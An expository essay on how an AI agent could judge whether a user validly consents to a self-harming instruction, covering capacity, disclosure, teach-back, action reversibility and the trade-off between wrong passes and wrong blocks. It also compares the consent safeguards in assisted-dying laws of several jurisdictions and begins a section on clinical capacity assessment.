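# Checking Consent Before an AI Agent Carries Out an Instruction That Harms Its User

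## Valid consent and the instructions that call for it

An AI agent is software that acts for a user. It answers questions like an ordinary chatbot, but it also pays bills, books and cancels appointments, sends messages and files forms. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes such assistants as systems that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, over an extended period and in line with what the user expects.

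Most instructions people give agents are harmless. A few, called self-harming instructions here, would gravely harm the user's body, health, finances or something else the user cannot easily get back. Adults are free to do many things that are bad for them, so the harm alone is no reason for an agent to refuse. Much depends on whether the user has validly consented, which the agent has to judge from a typed or spoken instruction and any records it can see.

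Three invented users show how much such instructions can differ:

- The savings case: a user who has not slept for two nights tells the agent at 3 a.m. to move all their retirement savings into one speculative investment.
- The treatment case: a chronically ill user tells the agent to cancel the appointments and prescriptions that keep them alive.
- The assisted-dying case: a terminally ill user, in a place where assisted dying (medical help to end one's life on request) is lawful, tells the agent to file the request and book the assessors.

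None of these users is asking for anything unlawful, and each may be serious. The sleepless user may also be in no state to decide. The chronically ill user may have had one bad week, or may have been thinking about stopping treatment for years. People disagree about whether an earlier death would harm the terminally ill user, but it would be irreversible.

### Acting and informing

A user who asks a chatbot how to move a pension gets an explanation, then must find the form, fill it in, perhaps ring the provider, and send it off. Each step takes time and gives the user a chance to reconsider or a clerk a chance to ask a question. These delays serve as a rough check on consent, though nobody designed them for that purpose. An agent removes them because it can send the form itself within seconds of the instruction, and it may have no way to undo the result.

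*Revisable by Design* (2026) formally divides an agent's state into an epistemic state, which is the context and information the agent has gathered, and a world state, which is the changes its actions have made to the outside world. Cutting back the context always restores the earlier epistemic state, but the world state can be restored only partly, and how far depends on the action.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three requirements for truly undoing a change. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person on whose authority the agent acts must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. The savings transfer fails the second requirement because the seller would have to agree to reverse the trade. A cancelled clinic appointment fails the third as soon as the clinic gives the slot to another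 patient.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that one high-level task can lead to many smaller actions across several services and other agents. A single permission at the start is therefore not enough. A user who says "get my spending under control" has not agreed to lose their health insurance. In *Decision making and consent* (2020), the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, requires them to make clear exactly what the patient is agreeing to and, except in an emergency, never to go beyond it. An agent likewise needs consent to the harmful act itself, in words the user would recognise, and not just to the general goal behind it.

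### Capacity, information and voluntariness

Consent makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes it as one party consenting to another party's doing something to them, under a certain description of what that is. The consent is valid when the person has capacity, is adequately informed and chooses voluntarily. These conditions come from medicine and medical research, and Manzini and colleagues apply them to AI assistants.

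Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, and clinicians have tests for it. For example, a man still groggy from a general anaesthetic lacks capacity when he agrees to sell his car to a visitor, even though he could make the same decision by the next evening.

Consent is uninformed when a woman accepts a "free upgrade" from her phone company without knowing that it restarts a two-year contract. It is involuntary when an employee "volunteers" to work through a holiday because the manager has threatened not to renew the contracts of those who refuse. People can also be pressured without a threat, and some of these quieter forms of pressure are among the hardest to spot.

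One condition can fail while the other two hold. The employee is clear-headed and knows exactly what the shift involves, but does not agree to it voluntarily. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that competence and voluntariness do not suffice either, because the person must also understand what she is authorizing. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022), which concerns autonomous systems, adds that the person's relevant beliefs must be true and that the party receiving the consent must not have misled them. This last requirement is especially important for an agent, because it receives the consent and may also be the user's main source of facts about the act.

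None of the conditions requires the choice to be wise. Doctors may not transfuse a Jehovah's Witness who has capacity and refuses blood on religious grounds, even to save the patient's life. The usual authority is the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who wrote that "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." The later legal philosopher Joel Feinberg held that the state may stop people from harming themselves when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary. The two positions are compatible. The gravity of the harm is a reason to examine how the person came to choose, but if the choice was voluntary, Mill's principle leaves it to them.

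A harder example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concerns a patient who refuses safe, urgent and beneficial surgery because he has misunderstood the facts. His refusal is uninformed, yet doctors may not operate on him by force. A refusal of bodily interference can count even where consent would not have been valid. In the treatment case, cancelling the appointments is also a way of refusing care. But an agent that leaves the bookings in place interferes much less than a doctor who forces treatment, because the user can still stay at home or ring the clinic. The interference is more serious for a user who cannot use a phone and depends on the agent for everything.

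### What the agent must disclose

For a user's consent to a grave act to be informed, the agent must first explain the act's consequences and the alternatives. The GMC guidance for doctors is a workable model. Doctors must normally explain the options, including taking no action, and the likely benefits, harms and uncertainties of each. They should mention any risk of serious harm, however unlikely, and any time limit on the decision, along with the effects of delay. They must also disclose relevant conflicts of interest and must not pressure patients to accept their advice.

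In the savings case, this means a short message giving the amount, its share of the user's total savings, the chance of losing most of it, any tax or exit charge, and the fact that the agent cannot reverse the trade. The message should also give alternatives, such as moving a tenth of the money or waiting until the morning. If the company that runs the agent earns a commission on the trade, the agent needs to tell the user that too.

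Someone asking for consent can easily leave out the alternatives, and courts take this omission seriously. *Consent*, a guide from MDDUS, a British organisation that defends doctors against claims, describes a patient who had a stroke after an angiogram (a scan of the blood vessels). Nobody had offered her an MRI scan, which carried no risk of stroke. She sued the hospital trust and won on that point.

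An agent must also decide how much to tell the user. The law has used three standards for this: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable person would want to know, and what this particular person would want to know given their own values. Agents have no settled professional custom to follow. The reasonable-person standard sets a minimum, and an agent with access to years of a user's messages and accounts could often go beyond it, towards the individual standard. But saying more isn't always better, because consent forms that list every serious risk can grow so long that people stop understanding them.

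Current evidence on AI systems as explainers comes almost entirely from medicine, and it is mixed. In *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*, Sidhu, Selvamogan and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots for everything a patient would need to know to consent to each of six cancer operations. Three surgeons scored the 24 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Average scores ranged from 47.1 out of 80 for DeepSeek to 72.3 for Gemini. Apart from source citations, all four chatbots scored lowest on describing what happens if the patient does not have the operation. Only one of the 24 answers tried to check whether the patient had understood. The study used models from July 2025, which are now well behind the best, and the prompt did not ask them to check understanding. The result therefore says more about what chatbots do by default than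 about what they can do.

*Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies and reports randomised evidence that patients with AI assistance understood the risks of a procedure better than patients in a physician-led consent process. Only three of the studies were randomised trials, and all three raised some concerns about bias. The AI-generated text was usually above the recommended eighth-grade reading level, but in one study, asking ChatGPT to simplify its text lowered it from a twelfth-grade level to between seventh and eighth grade with little loss of quality.

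### Asking the user to restate it

Disclosure does not guarantee understanding, and people judge their own understanding poorly. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) gave 275 Romanian adults a description of a medical procedure, tested them on it, and asked how well they thought they had understood. The correlation between feeling informed and scoring well was only 0.35. Participants found the consequences of refusing harder to grasp than the purpose or the risks, and the chatbots also described those consequences worst. This topic matters a great deal for an agent because doing nothing is nearly always one of the user's options.

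A box marked "I understand" is weak evidence that a person understands. Asking "Do you have any questions?" is not much better, since a person who has missed a key fact does not know to ask about it. Professionals often fail to check understanding even when they believe they do. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent* (2021), 88% of research staff said they confirm participants' understanding, most of them by asking for questions. An earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions found no confirmation of understanding in nearly 83%.

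The better-supported method is teach-back, in which the person restates the information in their own words. Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022) describe the steps in *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*. The clinician explains, then says something like "I want to make sure I explained correctly", which makes the clinician responsible for being clear and keeps the patient from feeling tested. The patient restates the information, the clinician corrects any errors or omissions, and they repeat the process until the patient's account is adequate. In one surgical script, from *The "teach-back" method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, the clinician asks specifically for the risks, benefits and alternatives.

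An agent could run the same loop. In the savings case, it would check whether the user mentions that this is all their retirement money, that they could lose most of it, that nobody can reverse the trade, and that they could wait. The reply "If this fails I'll have only the state pension, and I can't undo it" covers most of these points, while "It's a great opportunity and I'm sure" covers none.

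Fink, Prochazka and colleagues (2010), in *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back*, randomised 575 patients at seven US veterans' hospitals. Restating raised the average comprehension score modestly, from 68.2% to 71.4%, and took 2.6 extra minutes. For an agent, the most important use of restating is to catch the occasional user who believes something badly false. The average score is of little help in judging that use, and the trial did not report how many such people the method found.

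Teach-back also tests only whether the user understands. A user under threat can restate the facts correctly, and so can someone else using the user's phone. A user can also paste back the agent's own words, which is a reason to ask about a consequence in the user's own life ("What would you live on?") instead of asking for a summary. Some users don't need teach-back. A patient who has managed an illness for twenty years may know more than the agent about stopping treatment, and quizzing them would be pointless and insulting.

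### Which instructions need a check

Whether an instruction calls for a consent check depends on how severe, reversible and direct the harm would be. Severity is how much the user stands to lose relative to what they have, so the same loss is more severe for a user who needs the money for rent than for one who can easily spare it.

Developers have already done much of the work on reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi grade agent actions by how well they can be undone. R0 actions only read, R1 actions can be reversed exactly, R2 actions can be reversed to something acceptably close for the user, and R4, the highest grade, includes sending content to outsiders and any action the classifier does not recognise. Of 536 software tools in their registry, 62% are R0 and 21% are R4. These labels are uncertain, since one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help and his ratings matched the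 registry on 75. In finance, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats drafting a document for a person as fully reversible and moving funds as irreversible. An agent could therefore prepare the entire savings transfer without risk if it left the final step undone.

Reversibility cannot stand in for severity, as Waghmare and Sufi stress, because harm can occur before anyone reverses the action. A user who cancels a prescription can renew it a week later, but for some patients a week without the medication is too long. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), a security paper, grades an action partly by whether its effects reach beyond the user's own objects. That measure makes sense for attacks, but an instruction can seriously harm the user while affecting only their own accounts.

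Directness is how little stands between the agent's act and the harm. An intermediate step counts only if at that step someone examines the request. For example, assessors examine a request for assisted dying before anything happens, but when an agent cancels an appointment through a clinic's booking system, quite possibly nobody asks why.

| Instruction | Severity | Can the user undo it? | What stands between act and harm | Consent check? |
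|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a resignation letter | None until sent | Yes | The user has to send it | No |
| Buy a cheap non-refundable ticket | Low | No | Nothing | No |
| Move all retirement savings | Grave | No | Nothing | Yes |
| Cancel life-sustaining treatment | Possibly fatal | Partly, with delay | Time, and perhaps an alert clinic | Yes |
| File an assisted-dying request | Death, if the process runs its course | The request, yes; the death, no | Assessors | Yes, and the assessors make one |

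An agent needs no consent check before it provides information, writes a draft, causes a small loss or makes a change the user can reverse before it does serious damage. Some of these actions may still deserve an ordinary "are you sure?". *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system that asks for this kind of confirmation. Its developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user about the "always" actions, runs the "never" actions without asking, and has a language model decide whether to ask about the "maybe" actions. Asking catches slips and misread instructions, but a "yes" does not show that the user is fit to decide.

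### Wrong passes and wrong blocks

A check can make two kinds of error. A wrong pass lets through a request to which the user did not validly consent, and a wrong block stops one to which they did. In the savings case, a wrong pass could leave the user without the money they need to retire. In the assisted-dying case, a wrong block could make a dying person spend some of their remaining weeks arguing with software about a decision they made long ago. In the treatment case, a wrong block puts a program's judgment of what the patient wants above the patient's own.

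Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rejects treating blocking as the safe default for its own systems. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially" safe, and that users are intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them.

A consent check can perform well and still stop more users who have validly consented than users who have not. Suppose that 1,000 users give grave instructions and 50 of them have not validly consented. A check that stops 90% of the invalid requests and only 10% of the valid ones would let 5 invalid requests through and stop 95 valid ones, so about two in three of the people it stopped would have been entitled to go ahead. These figures are invented, but the same pattern can occur when valid requests far outnumber invalid ones. Making the check stricter would let fewer invalid requests through but stop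 more valid ones, so reducing both errors requires a more accurate check.

Consent checks have to be rare enough for users to take them seriously. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs through their safety gate and found that it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about one and a half times per task. People who see a prompt that often are likely to stop reading it.

The two errors also differ in how long their effects last. Blocking the sleepless investor's transfer until morning does little harm unless the offer really does expire overnight, but the transfer, once made, may be permanent. For a person with weeks to live, a night's delay matters more, and a month's delay might amount to a refusal.

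Assisted dying is the comparison here because it has the most developed procedure for checking consent to an irreversible harm to oneself. Legislators have had to specify who checks what, in which order and how many times, knowing that wrongly approving a request ends a life and wrongly refusing one can leave a dying person to suffer against their will.

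## What assisted-dying laws require before a request counts

Oregon's assisted-dying law has been in force since 1997, longer than any other American state's, and most later American laws follow its outline. It covers adults whose disease will probably cause death within six months. A doctor may prescribe the lethal drug, but only the patient may administer it. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Revised Statute* gives the full text.

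### One request in Oregon

Suppose that on 1 March a patient with advanced cancer tells her attending physician, the doctor mainly responsible for treating the cancer, that she wants to use the act. This spoken request starts a 15-day waiting period.

The doctor now has to decide whether her disease is terminal and whether she is capable and asking voluntarily. She is "capable" if a court, one of her two doctors, a psychiatrist or a psychologist considers her able to make and communicate health-care decisions. The statute prescribes no test for this. The doctor must also tell her the diagnosis, the prognosis, the risks and probable result of the medication, and the feasible alternatives, including hospice care and pain control. He must recommend that she tell her next of kin, but he can't deny her request if she declines.

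A second doctor, qualified to diagnose her disease, then examines her and her records. This consulting physician must confirm the diagnosis in writing and verify that she is capable, informed and acting voluntarily. If either doctor suspects that a psychiatric disorder or depression is impairing her judgement, that doctor must refer her for what the statute calls counseling, which in practice is an assessment by a psychiatrist or psychologist. Nobody may prescribe until the assessor has ruled out such impairment. Depression disqualifies her only if it impairs her judgement.

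If both doctors are satisfied by 8 March, she can then sign a written request in front of two witnesses, who attest that to the best of their knowledge she is capable and nobody is coercing her. One witness must not be a relative or an heir, and must not own, run or work for the facility treating her. The other may be her son, even if he inherits the house. Her attending physician may not be a witness.

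She can repeat the spoken request on 16 March at the earliest. The doctor must offer her a chance to withdraw it and, immediately before writing the prescription, must check again that her decision is informed. The prescription must come at least 15 days after the first spoken request and at least 48 hours after the written one. A waiting period does not apply to a patient who will probably die before it ends, provided the doctor certifies this in her record.

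The patient may withdraw her request at any time, in any manner and "without regard to his or her mental state", so she needs capacity to make the request but not to withdraw it. The same rule would suit an AI agent, which can act on a sleepless user's "stop the transfer" even when their "make the transfer" does not count.

Once the doctor has written the prescription, the statute requires no further check on the patient's decision. The doctor advises her to have someone with her when she takes the medication, but the law does not require this. The last required check that she still wants to die may therefore come weeks or months before she takes the medication. Some people never take it. Doctors wrote prescriptions for 637 people in 2025, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Death with Dignity Act prescriptions continued rise in 2025* (2026). The Oregon Health Authority's *2025 Oregon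 Death with Dignity Act Data Summary* (2026) counts 400 deaths that year from prescribed medication, as reported by late January 2026. The two groups overlap only in part, since a prescription from one year may be used in the next.

Some of Oregon's protections restrict people other than the patient. It is a Class A felony to coerce or unduly influence a patient into making a request, or to forge a request or conceal or destroy a withdrawal in order to bring about the patient's death. No contract or will may affect whether a person makes or withdraws a request, and no insurer may make a policy or its price depend on one. These provisions are meant to remove reasons to pressure a patient, rather than to help a doctor detect pressure during a consultation.

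### What New York changed

New York's act took effect on 5 August 2026. It keeps the six-month prognosis, the two doctors and the rule that only the patient may administer the drug, but changes much of the rest. The legislature passed the bill in 2025 and amended it early in 2026 after negotiating extra safeguards with Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed it on 6 February, as News 12 New York reported.

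The largest change concerns capacity. Under the first text, as in Oregon, doctors would refer a patient to a mental-health professional only if they suspected a problem. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the public health law and the education law* (2026) made the evaluation compulsory for every patient and removed psychiatric nurse practitioners from those who may carry it out, leaving only psychiatrists and psychologists.

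Under the New York State Education Department's *Mental Health Professional Guidance*, the evaluator decides only whether the patient can understand and appreciate the nature and consequences of the decision, including the benefits, risks and alternatives, and reach an informed decision. The evaluator reports an independent conclusion in writing to both doctors. A finding that the patient lacks capacity rules out a prescription, but it is not a finding about the patient's capacity to make other decisions.

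The two doctors and the witnesses remain responsible for judging whether the request is voluntary. Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2899-H* (2026) requires the consulting physician to confirm this in writing, along with the illness, the patient's capacity and the informed decision. Unlike Oregon, New York does not let the inheriting son serve as a witness. The New York State Senate's *Request process* (2026) bars both witnesses from being a relative, a domestic partner, an heir, anyone else who would gain financially from the death, someone who works for the facility, or a person who holds the patient's health-care proxy or power of attorney. Interpreters may not benefit financially from the death either, according to a list of added safeguards hosted by the New York State Education Department (2026). This makes sense because an interpreter with a stake in the death could distort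 both the question and the answer.

The patient makes one spoken request instead of Oregon's two, but it must be recorded on audio or video and kept permanently in the medical record. A patient who cannot speak may use another familiar method of communication. The attending physician must normally examine the patient in person, but a video consultation is allowed if travelling would cause undue pain or suffering, or an extraordinary expense or logistical burden.

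New York also starts its waiting period after the assessments, whereas Oregon starts it before them. Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2899-F* sets five days between writing the prescription and filling it, again with an exemption for a patient who may die sooner. A New York patient whose appointments fall close together can therefore finish sooner than an Oregon patient but, unless exempt, still has five days after the last professional approves the request.

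In the assisted-dying case, the user wants an AI agent to file the request. New York law requires the patient to make the request personally. It "may not be made by any other individual", including a health-care agent or other surrogate, and an advance directive cannot make it either. The legislators had human agents in mind, but the law also requires a recorded spoken request and a signature before two witnesses, which would be hard to reconcile with software submitting the request by itself. An AI agent could still find a willing doctor, book the appointments and print the form.

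### Canada's two sets of rules

Canada's *Criminal Code* requires a "grievous and irremediable medical condition", but not a prognosis of six months or less. The person must have a serious and incurable illness, disease or disability, be in an advanced state of irreversible decline, and have enduring suffering that they find intolerable and that cannot be relieved under conditions they consider acceptable. They must also be an adult who is eligible for publicly funded health care, capable of making health decisions and free of external pressure. Doctors and nurse practitioners may assess the request, and either the clinician or the person may administer the lethal drug.

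In Canada, a clinician must first judge whether the person's natural death is reasonably foreseeable, which does not require estimating how long the person has left. This judgment determines which set of safeguards applies. Officials call the set for foreseeable deaths track 1 and the other track 2.

Both tracks require a written request, signed before an independent witness after a clinician has told the person that they have a qualifying condition. A second clinician must confirm in writing that the person meets every criterion. The two clinicians must be independent, so neither may mentor or supervise the other or knowingly stand to gain from the death beyond ordinary pay. Immediately before the act, the clinician must give the person a chance to withdraw and must obtain their express consent. On track 1, a person at risk of losing capacity can waive this final consent in advance.

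Track 1 has no waiting period. On track 2, at least 90 clear days must pass between the start of the first assessment and the assisted death, although the clinicians may agree to a shorter time if the person is about to lose capacity. Because the 90 days are counted from the assessment rather than the request, someone who has wanted an assisted death for two years must still wait. The period is therefore more a minimum length for the assessment than a time for the person to reflect.

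The other track 2 rules suggest that the time is for exploring other ways to relieve the suffering. If neither clinician has expertise in the condition that causes it, one of them must consult somebody who does. The clinicians must tell the person about means of relief such as counselling, disability support, community services and palliative care, and make sure that the person has been offered consultations with the professionals who provide them. Both clinicians must then agree that the person has seriously considered these options, though the person does not have to accept any of them. This requires more than disclosure or teach-back, because a person could restate every option perfectly without having weighed any of them.

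Some changes have loosened safeguards. The Department of Justice Canada's *Legislative Background* to Bill C-7, which created the two tracks in 2021, labels two entries "eased safeguard". The bill required only one independent witness and allowed that witness to be someone paid to provide the patient's health or personal care, though still not one of the two assessors.

Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* recorded 16,499 assisted deaths in 2024, about 5% of all deaths in the country, and 4.4% of the assisted deaths were on track 2, according to The Canadian Press' *Most assisted deaths in Canada come after cancer diagnosis, annual report finds* (2025). The 90-day rule and the extra consultations therefore applied to roughly 730 people.

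Canada's rules may soon change. Mental illness alone does not currently qualify, but that exclusion is due to lapse in March 2027. Bill C-41 would extend it indefinitely, and would let people with a diagnosis such as Alzheimer's disease make advance requests in provinces that choose to allow them (Aiello, 2026, *Liberals table bill restricting access to MAID for mental illness*). *Breaking down Bill C-41* (Magennis and Carlson, 2026) points out that "indefinitely" here means until a future Parliament changes the law. The government tabled the bill on 27 October 2026 and had restricted debate on it by 17 November, when opposition MPs were asking for more study (Morrison, 2026, *Liberals limit debate on assisted dying bill as Conservatives call for changes*). Below the federal level, Bill 18 would limit eligibility to people whose death is foreseeable within 12 months, though it was not yet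 in force when a 2026 committee report from the Parliament of Canada described it.

### The Netherlands and Belgium

The Dutch act of 2002 has far fewer procedural steps than any of these. It requires no maximum life expectancy, waiting period or witnesses, and a spoken request is enough. Instead, it lists requirements of due care, most of which concern what the doctor must be convinced of. The doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, and that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement. The doctor must have informed the patient about their situation and outlook, and the two must have concluded together that no reasonable alternative exists. At least one independent doctor must also see the patient and give a written opinion.

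The joint conclusion that Dutch law requires is stricter than the Canadian rule on alternatives. A Canadian patient has to consider the options seriously, while a Dutch doctor who thinks a reasonable option remains may not go ahead. However, the Dutch doctor must consult an independent colleague but doesn't legally need the colleague's agreement, whereas in Oregon, New York and Canada a second assessor who says no blocks the request unless another assessor can properly confirm it.

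Belgium passed its law in the same year and wrote more of the procedure into it. The request must be voluntary, well considered, repeated and free of external pressure, and the patient must put it in writing. The doctor must hold several conversations with the patient over a reasonable period, consult an independent colleague, and discuss the request with the nursing team in regular contact with the patient. Nurses may see who visits and how the patient talks when the doctor is out of the room. If the patient is not expected to die in the near future, the doctor must also consult a specialist, and at least a month must pass between the written request and the euthanasia.

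Both countries allow assisted dying for some minors, under additional conditions, and for patients whose suffering is psychiatric.

### Victoria and Switzerland

Under the 2017 act in the Australian state of Victoria, the patient makes a first request, two doctors assess it in turn, the patient signs a declaration before two witnesses, and the patient then makes a final request. A doctor who cannot decide whether the patient has capacity must refer the patient to a specialist. The patient also appoints a contact person responsible for returning any unused medication. The coordinating doctor must obtain a permit from the state's health department before anyone can prescribe the medication.

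The original act also barred health workers from raising the subject first, so that no patient would hear the idea as a recommendation. The state parliament amended the act in 2025 to lift that ban. The amendments also shorten the minimum time between the first and final requests from nine days to five, and extend the prognosis limit from six months for most diseases to twelve months for all.

Switzerland has no dedicated assisted-dying statute. Its criminal code punishes helping someone to die only if the helper has selfish motives. Killing someone at their own request remains a crime, so the person must perform the last act. The person must also have capacity, which a doctor assesses before prescribing. Most requirements that other countries set by statute come instead from the rules of private right-to-die organisations and from professional guidelines. The Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences,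 for example, tells doctors to hold at least two detailed conversations, normally two weeks apart. The authorities investigate each assisted death as an unnatural death.

### A design that never became law

England and Wales came close to adopting a system with more stages than most of these. Kim Leadbeater, a Labour MP, introduced the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill in October 2024, and the House of Commons passed it in June 2025. It covered adults expected to live six months or less.

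The bill would have required a person to sign a first declaration before a coordinating doctor and another witness. The coordinating doctor would have assessed whether the person had capacity, was informed and was free from coercion. After a seven-day reflection period, an independent doctor would have made the same assessment. The case would then have gone to a panel of a senior lawyer, a psychiatrist and a social worker. The panel would have had to hear from the person, except in exceptional circumstances, and to refuse the request if any member voted against it or abstained. After approval, there would have been a second reflection period of 14 days, or 48 hours if the person was likely to die within a month. The person would then have signed a second declaration, and the coordinating doctor would have checked capacity and voluntariness again before the final step.

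The first version of the bill gave the decision to a High Court judge, and some MPs who had voted for it on that basis objected when the panel replaced the court. Leadbeater argued that a panel with three kinds of expertise would do better than a judge alone. Sir James Munby, a former president of the High Court's Family Division, argued that neither arrangement would test a request adequately.

The Royal College of Psychiatrists announced in May 2025 that it could not support the bill as it stood. One of its objections was that the bill relied on the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which was not designed for decisions to end one's life. Under that act, assessors presume that an adult has capacity unless they establish otherwise. The college also wanted assessors to look for unmet needs, such as untreated depression, pain or loneliness, that might lie behind the wish to die. Supporters of the bill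 replied that doctors already use the act for grave decisions, including the refusal of life-sustaining treatment, and know how to apply it.

The bill ran out of time in the House of Lords in April 2026. The Commons defeated its successor on 11 September 2026.

### The systems compared

In the table, a disinterested witness is one without a family or financial stake in the death. The exact exclusions vary.

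| System | Who is eligible | Who assesses capacity | Check on voluntariness | Witnesses | Minimum wait | Second assessor | Approval before or review after | Last confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Adults, death expected within 6 months | Both doctors; a psychiatrist or psychologist if in doubt | Both doctors; witnesses attest | Two, one disinterested | 15 days from first request, 48 hours from written request | Must confirm | Annual review of a sample of records | Offer to withdraw at second spoken request; informed decision verified before prescribing |
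| New York | Adult residents, death expected within 6 months | Both doctors, and always a psychiatrist or psychologist | Both doctors; witnesses attest | Two, both disinterested | 5 days between writing and filling the prescription | Must confirm | No outside approval; recording and documents stay on file | No separate step; patient may withdraw at any time |
| Canada | Adults with a grievous and irremediable condition | Both clinicians | Both clinicians | One, independent; may be a paid carer | None on track 1; 90 clear days on track 2 | Must confirm | Reporting after | Express consent immediately before the act, unless waived on track 1 |
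| Netherlands | Unbearable suffering without prospect of improvement; some minors | The doctor, with an independent doctor's opinion | The same | None | None | Must be consulted | Review of every reported case | No separate step |
| Belgium | Unbearable suffering from an incurable condition; some minors | The doctor; extra assessment for minors | Repeated conversations; nursing team | None for a current request | 1 month if death is not near | Must be consulted; a third doctor if death is not near | Review of every reported case | No separate step; patient may withdraw at any time |
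| Victoria | Adults, death expected within 6 months (12 for neurodegenerative disease); 12 for all under the 2025 amendments | Both doctors; a specialist if in doubt | Both doctors; witnesses attest | Two, at most one from the family | 9 days between first and final request; 5 under the 2025 amendments | Must confirm | Permit before, board review after | A further witnessed request if a clinician performs the act |
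| Switzerland | No illness set by statute; the person must have capacity | The prescribing doctor | Guidelines and organisations' own rules | None by statute | None by statute | None by statute | Official investigation of every death | The person performs the last act |
| England and Wales bill (never law) | Adults, death expected within 6 months | Both doctors, then the panel | Both doctors, then the panel | One besides the doctor | 7 days, then 14 (or 48 hours) | Must confirm | Panel approval before | Second declaration; doctor checks again before the act |

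### Approval before the act and review after it

In every jurisdiction with its own assisted-dying statute, doctors examine the request before anyone acts on it. Jurisdictions differ on whether and when someone outside the medical team also reviews it.

Victoria's permit and the English panel are forms of prior approval, meant to stop a wrong pass while the person is still alive. An outsider may notice a missing signature, a witness who stands to inherit, or a second assessor who is not independent. A permit official works mainly from the forms, but the English panel would also have questioned people, so it might have picked up pressure that both doctors had missed. Prior approval takes time, which risks a wrong block if the patient dies or loses capacity while waiting.

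The Dutch and Belgian systems rely on review after the patient's death. A Dutch doctor reports each case to the municipal coroner, and the file goes to a regional committee that includes a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist. If the committee finds that the doctor did not meet the requirements of due care, it informs the prosecutors and the health inspectorate. In Belgium, a federal commission examines the doctor's report and can refer a case to the prosecutor by a two-thirds vote.

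Review after a death is aimed at the doctor, who knows beforehand that others will read the file. It comes too late to help a patient whose request should have been refused, but it can reveal patterns that no single case shows, such as one doctor always consulting the same agreeable colleague. Dutch doctors have a strong reason to submit to review because ending a life on request remains a crime in the Netherlands, and only a doctor who has both met the legal requirements and reported the death is exempt.

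Oregon's later review is light. The Oregon Health Authority inspects a sample of records each year and publishes statistics, but it says the law adds no oversight "distinct from what is done for other medical care". Most of the protection comes from the two doctors and the criminal penalties.

An agent's operator could run checks both before and after the agent acts. Reading the logs of a thousand grave instructions might show that the agent accepts "I'm sure" too easily from users who write at 3 a.m. That review would not help a user whose savings are already gone, so at least one check has to come before any act that nobody can reverse.

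## How capacity is assessed and how often assessors get it wrong

Where an assisted-dying law prescribes no test of capacity, as in Oregon, doctors mostly assess it the same way they assess a patient's capacity to accept or refuse ordinary treatment, such as an operation.

*Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) begins with a 75-year-old woman who has diabetes and a gangrenous ulcer on her left foot. Surgeons recommend amputating the leg below the knee. She refuses, saying that she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her doctor, who has known her for 15 years, has noticed growing confusion over the past year and thinks she may now be depressed.

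### The four abilities

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso group the legal standards for capacity under four abilities: understanding the relevant information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, reasoning about the options, and expressing a choice.

The doctor tests the woman's understanding with teach-back, asking her to explain the information in her own words. In a capacity assessment, a poor answer after several clear explanations is evidence that she cannot make the decision.

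Appreciation is harder to test. The woman might correctly say that untreated gangrene can kill, yet believe that her own foot is getting better. So the doctor asks what she believes is wrong with her and what she thinks will happen if nobody operates. Patients who fail this test are usually deluded or in extreme denial.

To assess her reasoning, the doctor asks how she reached her decision and why she thinks one option is better than the other. "I'd rather die whole than live without the leg" is a reason that fits her choice. The doctor doesn't have to think it's a good reason, because this part of the assessment covers only how she decides.

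One question is usually enough to check whether a patient can express a choice. A patient who cannot speak can answer another way. But a patient whose illness makes her change her mind every hour may have no settled choice to act on.

Appelbaum concludes that the woman has capacity if she can do all of this, even if she is depressed and in the early stages of dementia. Because her life is at stake, he would require a relatively high level of performance and consider calling a psychiatrist. He also advises doctors to assess patients at least twice, if time allows, before finding that they lack capacity. Doctors should, he says, look for treatable causes of impairment, such as fever, low oxygen or sedation.

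The best-known tool for scoring the four abilities is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T). It is a structured interview about the patient's own illness and options, and an experienced interviewer needs about 20 minutes to give and score it. Interviewers agree closely on the scores, but the scores alone do not determine whether a patient has capacity, because the assessor still has to combine them with everything else known about the patient. According to Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh (2025), in *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT-T and MacCAT-CR for monoclonal anti-beta-amyloid antibodies*, only 4% of psychiatrists use such tools.

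Shorter tests are informative only when the score is high or low. The Mini-Mental State Examination, a quick test of general mental functioning, is scored out of 30. A score below 19 means incapacity is highly likely. Studies disagree on how high a score must be to count as good evidence of capacity, with thresholds ranging from 23 to 26.

### The test in England and Wales

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, anyone who wants to overturn the presumption of capacity must prove incapacity on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). They must show that the person cannot do at least one of four things: understand the information relevant to the decision, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. They must also show that an impairment of, or a disturbance in, the working of the mind or brain causes this inability.

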